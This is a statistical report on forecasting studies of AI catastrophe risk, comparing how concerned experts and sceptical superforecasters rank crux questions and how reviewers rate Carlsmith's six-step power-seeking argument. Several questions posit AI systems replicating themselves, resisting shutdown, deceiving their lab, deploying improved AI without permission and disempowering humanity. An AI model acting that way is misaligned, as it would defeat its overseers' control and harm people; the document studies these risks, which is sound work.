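Those results apply to the questions as worded more than to their topics. Both groups considered convergent subgoals important to the wider argument, but one concerned participant expected to learn little from a demonstration of them because they thought it would be easy to produce. Many participants did not think 4% growth in the US would be very surprising, and one pointed to the internet boom of the late 1990s.

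The group medians also understate how much individuals expected to learn. When Rosenberg and colleagues identified each person's most informative 2030 question, the median value of those questions was 5.29% of maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. The best single question for the sceptics as a group reached only 1.15%, so they disagreed a good deal among themselves about what would change their minds. Choosing each person's highest value from many noisy answers inflates the individual figures somewhat.

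### How alike the full rankings are

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the groups' top questions as very different but do not report a rank correlation. The median belief-shift values they published for each group give a Spearman correlation of 0.28 over all 37 questions. This calculation gives tied questions their average rank and treats values below 10⁻¹⁵ as zero, because values that small are almost certainly rounding errors. Two unrelated orderings would correlate at least this well about one time in 20.

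| Comparison calculated from the published medians | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Belief-shift value, all 37 questions | 0.28 |
| Without the 2070 growth question | 0.27 |
| Without the six questions that have no value for either group | 0.02 |
| Savage scores, which give more weight to the top ranks | 0.03 |
| Percent of maximum, all 37 questions | 0.32 |
| Percent of maximum, without the same six questions | 0.12 |

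The modest agreement between the concerned experts and the sceptical forecasters is mostly about which questions are not worth studying. Without the six worthless questions, their rankings by belief-shift value are practically unrelated. A funder could use the agreement to avoid wasting money on those six, but it would help little in choosing among the rest.

These correlations are rough. Half of the questions have no value for the median sceptic, so the calculation treats them as tied. The sceptics' ranking is also unstable. Three questions appeared in two versions, and the sceptics' ranks for the two versions differed by 8 places for the replication question, 5 for a question about severe AI accidents, and 12 for a question about US policy, which required four of 12 proposed measures in one version and five in the other. The concerned group's ranks differed by 1, 1 and 7 places. An unstable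 ranking will tend to correlate weakly with any other group's ranking.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the rankings by drawing random groups of 11 from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. For the concerned group, the 2070 growth question and the alignment researchers' opinions stayed near the top in almost every draw. For the sceptics, the superforecasters' opinions ranked above each of the other questions in about 75% of draws, and the order of the remaining questions was mostly noise.

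The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package allows a better comparison because it contains each participant's probabilities, under an alias, for every question they answered. A researcher could rank the questions separately for each person and check whether two people from opposite camps agree less than two people from the same camp, which can't be done with the group medians. The individual data are still flawed, because participants changed their overall estimates during the project and so answered different questions from different starting points.

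The groups might rank questions differently because they disagree about how likely the events are. A sceptic who thinks AI will almost certainly not learn to replicate itself by 2030 expects to learn little from checking whether it has. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating each group's belief-shift values with the other group's probabilities. Using the concerned group's probabilities moves the one-hour replication question from 8th to 2nd among the sceptics' 2030 questions. Using the sceptics' probabilities moves a theoretical solution to alignment from 5th to 1st for the concerned group, and AI coding ability from 9th to 3rd.

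Those are large changes for particular questions, but the two groups' rankings still differ. The correlation between the concerned group's original ranking and the sceptics' recalculated one is only 0.30, so most of the difference must come from how the groups would interpret the answers.

These results don't measure decision value, because participants were not asked what they would do differently once a question was answered. One sceptic thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response, since both were far too high. For that person, a question whose answer moved their estimate from one figure to the other would have a large belief-shift value but a decision value of zero.

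### Closing the gap between two people

To calculate the value of discrimination for two people, suppose their current estimates are a and b. The measure of disagreement between them adds up the divergence D from the belief-shift formula in both directions:

J(a, b) = D[a, b] + D[b, a]

If the estimates become a₁ and b₁ when the event happens, and a₀ and b₀ when it doesn't, then:

Value of discrimination = J(a, b) − [w × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × J(a₀, b₀)]

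The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it by converting the probabilities to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. The answer to a question should reduce disagreement if the question's overall score is positive, and increase it if the score is negative.

In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Both would say 60% if AI reached human-level general ability, but Alice is 99% sure that this will happen and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Their disagreement, J, is 1.28. It would drop to zero if AI reached that level and rise to 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AI reaching that level is 50%, so the expected disagreement afterwards is about 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.5.

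No real question came close to that. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In 49 of them, one version or the other of the replication question was the best 2030 question for reducing disagreement. The runner-up, about AI writing and deploying better AI without permission, was best for seven. The one-hour replication question would still remove only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair.

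That pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would hardly change either way. Their gap would therefore widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30 after a yes and narrow to about 19 after a no. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point smaller than the current gap.

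Even that one point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the event. Forecasters with coherent probabilities can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed them. If both used Yael's 31.5% for the event, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. It shrinks under the compromise because the compromise makes a "no" more likely than Yael believes. So a question narrows the gap in percentage points mainly when the two people disagree about what will happen, and the one who turns out to be wrong has to revise their estimate.

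By the same arithmetic, the best question for one group to study can increase disagreement. The question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried ranked first for the concerned group, but it would increase disagreement between the median pair by about 10%. Both members of the pair, Riley and a sceptic called Claire, thought the researchers would probably stay worried. If they did, Riley's estimate would rise from 30% to 34%, while Claire's would stay close to zero.

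### Small updates and shared wording

Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons why no 2030 question closed much of the gap. The period from 2030 to 2100 is long, so early events may not reveal much about it. The researchers may also have missed better questions. Low estimates also leave little room for expected movement, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%.

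One sceptic ran into this limit during the project. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, then estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast must already be too low and eventually raised it a hundredfold. Percent of maximum corrects for a sceptic's small updates, but it can't correct a forecast that contradicts the sceptic's own expectations.

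The groups may also have pictured different events when answering the same question. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft, gave the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system resisting powerful governments' efforts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that technically meets the definition. They would report different updates even if they would react the same way to any particular event. Some of the apparent disagreement about what matters could therefore come from different interpretations of the question. Tighter definitions would only partly reduce it.

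Another problem is that a panel chosen by the concerned group would judge whether a theoretical solution to alignment existed. If the panel said yes, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The two groups may rank this question differently because they differ in how much they trust the panel as well as in how much they care about alignment.

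People who consider the same question informative can also disagree about what the answer means. The 2070 growth question was whether world output would, within a single year, rise at least 15% above its previous record. It had the highest belief-shift value for the concerned group, at 8.93% of maximum. But six of the group's members thought such growth would lower the risk, because it would suggest that people could control very capable AI, while five thought it would raise the risk. Across both groups, ten people would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would not change them.

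More time to think could also reverse an answer. The question about severe AI accidents required two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

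Participants weren't always good at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet one of them cut an estimate from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Belief-shift values are based entirely on such predictions, so a low value may mean only that a person hasn't imagined the event in detail.

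Much of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people.

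Their estimates were also much closer over a longer period. Both groups estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one occurring in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group placed 35 percentage points of its total before 2100, while the sceptics placed only 7.6 before 2100 and 20 after 2200. Two people who disagree in this way might both want to know how quickly AI gains power over the physical world, but few of the 2030 questions addressed that directly.

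The project also produced a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### What events have answered since 2023

Most of the questions remain open until around 2030. A question can resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until its deadline. The agreement expected from the replication question would therefore not come before the deadline, because it depends on a no. An early yes would be more likely to move the median pair further apart.

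AI has already done what the mathematics question described. The question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would formally decide the question.

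In 2023 the median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic 20%, so it surprised the concerned group more. Neither group had expected it to change the risk of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, and at least half of the sceptics who answered expected no change. If those conditional forecasts were right, the result should have left the two groups disagreeing about as much as before.

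The coding question, whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, is harder to judge. Both groups thought a yes more likely than not. AI has already written far more than 10,000 lines in one project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. But one successful project does not show that AI can reliably avoid every bug. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 25% if the answer was yes and 16% if it was no, so a yes would change its members' estimates little.

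The individual forecasts in the data package come from the 2023 project, so they do not show whether either group has since changed its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament had 169 participants and also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this is only indirect evidence about the 22 people in the AI study. It gives a funder no strong reason to prefer one group's ranking to the other's.

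The institute's 2026 panel of AI experts suggests that some capability questions may be more informative than the 2023 results imply. The panel's median risk estimate was five times as high with rapid AI progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. In 2023, narrow milestones such as coding and mathematics had little or no value for the median sceptic. A question about the overall pace of progress may work better because it combines many milestones, but the 2026 results do not show whether the sceptical superforecasters would respond as the AI experts did.

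## Interviews that looked for the most informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in which people with high and low estimates of AI risk rated the same questions. The study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), mainly tested whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. The comparison between camps was a by-product, and only 19 people rated the questions. But the sceptics rated most of their questions twice, two months apart, so their disagreement with the experts can be compared to their disagreement with their own earlier answers.

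### From 24 interviews to 13 questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to build conditional trees, which are chains of possible events at successive dates, each with an estimate of how far it would change the final risk. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then thought of events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, that would greatly raise their estimate. They picked the best one and repeated the exercise for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the most valuable questions.

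The interviews produced 75 questions. Most of the ideas came from worried people, since 13 of the 21 experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. Questions that would matter mainly to sceptics were therefore less likely to be included.

Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about a minute rating each question. The experts had less time, so five colleagues and collaborators who knew their views well stood in for them. The researchers used these ratings to choose 13 questions for a longer survey. They took favourites from each side, a question that seemed valuable to both, questions likely to reduce disagreement, and two picked at random from those that both sides had ranked in the bottom half. The last two were popular questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

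This filter probably made the two camps look less alike. A question could pass because one camp liked it, but most that neither liked dropped out. Much of the agreement in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was about which questions were worthless, so the camps' rankings of all 75 questions might have matched better than their rankings of the 13.

For the longer survey, the same eight superforecasters, whose mean estimate of the risk was 0.25%, spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven concerned experts, whose mean estimate was 16.8%, each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated any one question. The survey is not an independent check on the earlier study, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in that study too. The experts also overlapped substantially with the earlier study's concerned group, as Avital Morris, one of the researchers,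 wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of *Conditional Trees*.

The interviews produced better questions, according to the superforecasters' ratings. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models had almost no value.

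### Two rankings with the same first choice

The table ranks the questions by mean percent of maximum, separately for the 2030 questions and the later ones.

| Event | Sceptical rank | Concerned rank | Sceptical, % of maximum | Concerned, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | | |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or movement | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2 | 4 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
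| Experts say extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 3 | 6 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| A leading lab's AI is found to have acted deceptively | 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 5 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AI arms race between countries or companies | 6 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously on a large scale | 7 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| **By 2040, 2050 or 2070** | | | | |
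| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 1 | 4 | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| High AI spending, with alignment hard and politicians inattentive | 2 | 2 | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| No aligned general-purpose AI exists | 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity soars | 4 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy surges | 5 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| AI outscores graduate students in a broad exam | 6 | 3 | 0.14 | 4.19 |

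Both groups' first choice for 2030 was the same question, about AI systems taking away people's ordinary rights and access. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in one country froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Two unrelated rankings of seven questions would share a first choice one time in seven, so the match is not strong evidence by itself.

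Below first place, the experts' and superforecasters' 2030 lists have little in common. The experts ranked autonomous purchasing second, while the superforecasters ranked it last. The superforecasters ranked pathogens third, while the experts ranked them second to last.

McCaslin and colleagues do not report rank correlations, so those given here are calculated from their published means. Spearman's correlation between the groups is 0.21 for the seven 2030 questions, 0.31 for the six later ones and about 0.04 for all 13. Two random orders of seven questions would match at least as well as the groups' 2030 lists about one time in three.

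The overall figure is lower than either part because the groups disagree about which period is more informative. For the experts, later questions averaged 5.9% of maximum, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043) and held up when any one question or respondent was removed. For the superforecasters, the later questions from the interviews scored only slightly higher than the earlier ones.

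Experts and superforecasters can also rank a question similarly even though the same answer would move their risk estimates in opposite directions. If no aligned general-purpose AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their risk estimates by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that no general-purpose AI of any kind would exist.

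The shared first choice would almost double the experts' estimates, which is puzzling because the earlier study's question about severe AI accidents lowered the concerned group's median after an hour's thought. Morris suggested that the experts may expect a weaker public response when AI takes away people's access than when it kills people, or that losing access may be harder to recover from. She also warned against reading too much into answers from four to six people.

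### One person's influence on the top score

The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranked first largely because of one person, for whom its value was 25% of the maximum. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave the event a 0.5% chance, and would raise the risk to 10% if it happened. Half of their extinction risk therefore came from futures where the event occurs (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18%, but would hardly change their risk estimates if it happened. Their mean value for the question was about 0.5% of the maximum, below the full group's mean for four other 2030 questions.

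McCaslin and colleagues chose means because an unusual answer in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to report the answer, but it only weakly supports saying that the superforecasters as a group ranked the question first. Medians, however, can hide such answers. The quick filter ranked the superforecasters' answers by median and discarded a question about AI accidentally killing more than a million people, followed by an ineffective global response. When the researchers restored it in a follow-up survey for the superforecasters, it had the highest mean of any question, at 6.34%, again largely because of one respondent.

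No difference between two questions' means was statistically significant in either group. The researchers report a p-value of 1 for most comparisons, partly because of a strict correction for making many comparisons. Eight questions form 28 pairs, so if the correction multiplies each p-value by 28, anything above 0.036 becomes 1. A p-value of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the questions are equally informative. The survey was too small to tell the questions apart, and they may still differ a good deal.

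The researchers also checked the rankings in two other ways. One used standardised scores, which express each answer as its distance from that person's own average, in standard deviations. This limits the influence of extreme answers, because someone who rates 15 questions cannot give any of them a score much above 3.6, however large the raw value is. It also adjusts for people who give high or low values to everything. It works less well for the experts, because each expert's average comes from only three or six questions and depends on which ones they happened to receive.

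The other check, called pairwise wins, measured how often each question beat the others in simulated groups of respondents. The researchers created these groups by resampling, as in the earlier study. A question no better or worse than the rest would win about 50% of the time. The table shows how the 2030 ranks change.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptical: mean | Sceptical: standardised | Sceptical: wins | Concerned: mean | Concerned: standardised | Concerned: wins |
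|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shut out by AI systems | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep learning revenue | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Extinction-level pathogens | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Deceptive AI | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Turing test | 5 | 4 | 5= | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| AI arms race | 6 | 6 | 5= | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous purchasing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With standardised scores, pathogens become the superforecasters' first choice but are the experts' last. The correlation between the groups falls from 0.21 to −0.14 for the 2030 questions and from 0.31 to 0.20 for the later ones. With pairwise wins instead, the correlations stay at about 0.22 and 0.31.

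The shared first choice won 83% of the superforecasters' pairwise comparisons and 87% of the experts', but resampling can't show whether an unusual person is typical of anyone outside the sample. If each simulation draws eight people and allows repeats, the one enthusiastic superforecaster appears in about two-thirds of the simulations (1 − (7/8)⁸ = 66%) and raises the question's mean each time.

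Statisticians have found related problems with resampled rankings. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that in some settings the standard bootstrap gets only the rough size of the uncertainty right. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) reports that bootstrap ranges for ranks can be too narrow when samples are very small.

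The question about deceptive AI has the most reliable ranking across these checks. It ranked between second and fourth for the superforecasters and third for the experts every time. The researchers had included it because the quick ratings suggested that both sides would find it informative. A funder looking for common ground would have better reason to start with this question than with the one both groups ranked first.

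The stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings on the 2030 questions. Autonomous purchasing, the experts' second choice, was one of the two random picks from the bottom half. On the later questions, the correlation was about 0.4. The experts' answers were too noisy to show how well the stand-ins understood them, but the filter may well have discarded questions that these experts would have rated highly.

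Ranking questions one at a time also ignores overlap between them. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of their leading questions: people shut out by AI systems, pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking AI. Their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. These combined effects can't be worked out from the effect of each event alone, because two warning signs may contain much of the same information. The experts didn't do this exercise, so nobody knows whether the two camps would choose the same set of questions.

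### The same forecasters two months apart

The superforecasters' quick ratings provide a rough test of their consistency. Everyone who rated the question about deep learning revenue in the first round gave it a value of zero, but two months later it ranked second for 2030. One respondent raised the question about people being shut out from 1.8% to 25% and lowered the pathogens question from 43% to 1.2%. That respondent supplied most of the top 2030 score in both rounds, but for different questions.

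Across all the 2030 questions and respondents, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Two people were very consistent, with correlations above 0.8, and five had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Answers to the later questions were more consistent, and five people had correlations of at least 0.9.

Comparing only the 11 questions that the experts rated and the superforecasters rated twice helps show whether the camps disagree by more than this. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from the published means.

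| Rankings compared | Six 2030 questions | Five later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, first and second round | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Superforecasters' second round and experts | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters' first round and experts | −0.26 | 0.50 |

The superforecasters' final rankings matched the experts' rankings about as well as they matched the superforecasters' own earlier rankings. For the later questions, agreement between the camps looks much better than the 0.31 found earlier because this comparison leaves out the question about AI outscoring graduate students. The experts ranked that question third and the superforecasters ranked it last, but we can't tell how stable the superforecasters' view was without a first-round rating.

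Psychologists use a simple formula for the way inconsistency weakens a correlation:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(consistency of group A × consistency of group B)

If the superforecasters' consistency on the 2030 questions is 0.14, the observed correlation would be only about √0.14, or 0.37, even if the experts were perfectly consistent and the two groups' underlying views were identical. If the experts were as inconsistent as the superforecasters, identical views would produce a correlation of 0.14, the figure in the table. Complete agreement hidden by noise could therefore explain the 2030 result. No agreement could also explain it, because two random orders of six questions correlate at 0.14 or more about 40% of the time.

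This comparison probably makes careful ratings look less consistent than they are. The first round allowed one minute per question instead of 20, the pathogens question was only partly written at that point, and news during the two months could have changed people's minds. A fair test would use the same questions and procedure both times, a few weeks apart.

The superforecasters' mean estimate of overall risk also changed, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the survey of combinations the following year. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs.

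### Disagreement within a camp

Two camps' rankings could also differ because most people disagree with each other, even within a camp. McCaslin and colleagues found large differences within both groups, and for every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer. The earlier study's individual data allow researchers to compare pairs of people within and across camps, which would help to show whether a difference is between the camps or just between individuals. Researchers would also need to ask the same people twice.

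The superforecasters' individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate how much they agree with each other. This is hardly possible for the experts, because they answered too few of the same questions. Two experts who each answered six of the 13 questions would have fewer than three in common on average, and two who each answered three would usually share one or none. The camps also differed in profession and forecasting experience, so even a clear difference between their rankings might have little to do with their estimates of the risk.

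Larger panels suggest that a person's group can be a poor guide to their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts about AI progress and its effects from 339 experts. Differences between individuals accounted for 51% of the variation, and each person's stated uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Yet computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups. These groups were based on occupation, so concerned and sceptical people could still differ more than these groups did.

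Group averages can also hide changes in individual views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 members of the same panel who twice forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, nine months apart, on a scale with a top level of 10. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points, but of all 264 members, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some will have had good reasons, since AI changed a lot in those nine months.

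Funders already work with rankings about as unreliable as this. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a study of nine US National Science Foundation programmes in which agreement between reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.37, on a coefficient with a maximum of 1. At the Austrian Science Fund it was between 0.38 and 0.55. These coefficients are not directly comparable with Spearman's, but they show that experts often disagree about research priorities without belonging to rival camps. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it studied, including reviewers' similarity, had only small effects on agreement.

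## The six-step argument for AI catastrophe and its reviewers

A forecaster's answers to crux questions reveal little of the reasoning behind them. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, divides the argument for AI catastrophe into six steps, and a dozen reviewers gave their own probabilities. The highest overall probability is more than three million times the lowest. Most reviewers worked from the same list of steps, so their doubts can be compared. Individual reviewers mostly doubt different steps, and merging some of the steps changes which one is doubted most.

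### Carlsmith's steps

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps hold:

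1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example over $1 trillion.
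5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith called his 5% figure a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", as quoted in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* says he raised it to more than 10% a year later, apparently without publishing new figures for the individual steps.

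### The reviewers' estimates

Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added two more in 2022 and 2023. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for steps 4–6 | – | – | >77 |
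| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
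| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. One of his reasons was the "multiple-stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, this could happen if forecasters forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or if they avoid probabilities close to 100% even where they fit.

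Five of the 12 reviewers also discussed whether there will be "warning shots", early AI accidents serious enough to make people act. One anonymous reviewer expected such accidents to prevent worse failures. Kokotajlo saw many ways that suitable ones might never happen, and Nate Soares doubted that people would respond adequately if they did. Neel Nanda wanted the argument to address warning shots separately. Because it has no separate step for them, a ranking of the six steps can't show how important these reviewers thought the question was.

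### Which steps separate the reviewers

The product of Eli Lifland's six probabilities is 74 times Ben Garfinkel's. Lifland's probability is 5 times as high for alignment difficulty, 2.7 times for disempowerment, 2.2 times for timelines, 1.8 times for high-impact failures, 1.3 times for catastrophe and 1.1 times for incentives. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps' contributions add up, alignment difficulty accounts for 37% of the gap, disempowerment for 23% and timelines for 18%.

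The same method works for all nine reviewers who gave a figure for each of the six steps. Each step's share is the covariance between the logarithm of its figure and the logarithm of the product, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the product. A step has a large share if reviewers differ widely on it and those who rate it low also have low products.

| Step | Share of the spread, nine reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
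|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 11% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the top two uncertainties in both columns. The order of the rest depends heavily on whether the group includes David Thorstad, whose probabilities multiply to a figure about 18,000 times smaller than the next lowest. Timelines rank third without him but hardly matter when he is included.

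Most of these estimates date from 2021. AI has advanced so much since then that David Wallace, for example, might no longer give APS systems only a 10% chance by 2070. New estimates could therefore show less disagreement about timelines.

These shares show where the reviewers disagree, which may not be what any of them would most like to find out. If all the reviewers were equally unsure about a step and gave it the same probability, its share would be zero.

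### Each reviewer's most doubtful step

The six steps can also be ranked for each reviewer by how far their probabilities fall short of certainty. The lower a step's probability, the higher the belief-shift value of a question that would settle that step and leave the others unchanged.

With Carlsmith's figures, learning that alignment is hard in the sense of step 3 would raise the risk from 5.1% to 12.8%, and learning that it isn't would reduce the risk to zero. Resolving that question has 24% of the maximum value, as does resolving the one about disempowerment. The figure is 11% each for timelines and high-impact failures, 6% for incentives and 1% for the final step.

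The nine reviewers disagree about which step is most doubtful. For Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and Thorstad it is alignment difficulty; for Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Levinstein, disempowerment; for Christian Tarsney and the first anonymous reviewer, high-impact failures; for Lifland, timelines; and for Nanda, incentives. The average Spearman correlation between two reviewers is 0.19. That small agreement comes from the final step, which six of the nine rank as least or joint least doubtful. Without that step, the average correlation is about −0.02.

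Optimists and pessimists may share a rough ordering that individual differences hide. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Levinstein have the highest products, and Thorstad, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner have the lowest. If we average the rankings within each group, alignment difficulty comes first in both, and the two average rankings correlate at 0.84. The correlation falls to 0.54 with four reviewers in each group, and nine people are too few to establish a shared ordering.

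### Low probability and uncertainty

A reviewer can give a step a low probability without being uncertain about it. Thorstad gives alignment difficulty 0.1%, so he is almost sure that the step is false. A question that settled it would still have 42% of the maximum value for him, because there is a tiny chance that the answer would raise his risk estimate a thousandfold, though only to 0.02%.

Research seldom settles a step. Suppose two people both put the probability that alignment is difficult at 40%. One expects a five-year research programme to move that figure to either 10% or 70%, while the other expects it to stay near 40%. Only the first has much reason to fund the programme, but they would have the same entry in the reviewers' table. Ranking the steps by how much there is to learn would require a range for each one and some idea of what evidence could narrow it.

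### Putting distributions on the steps

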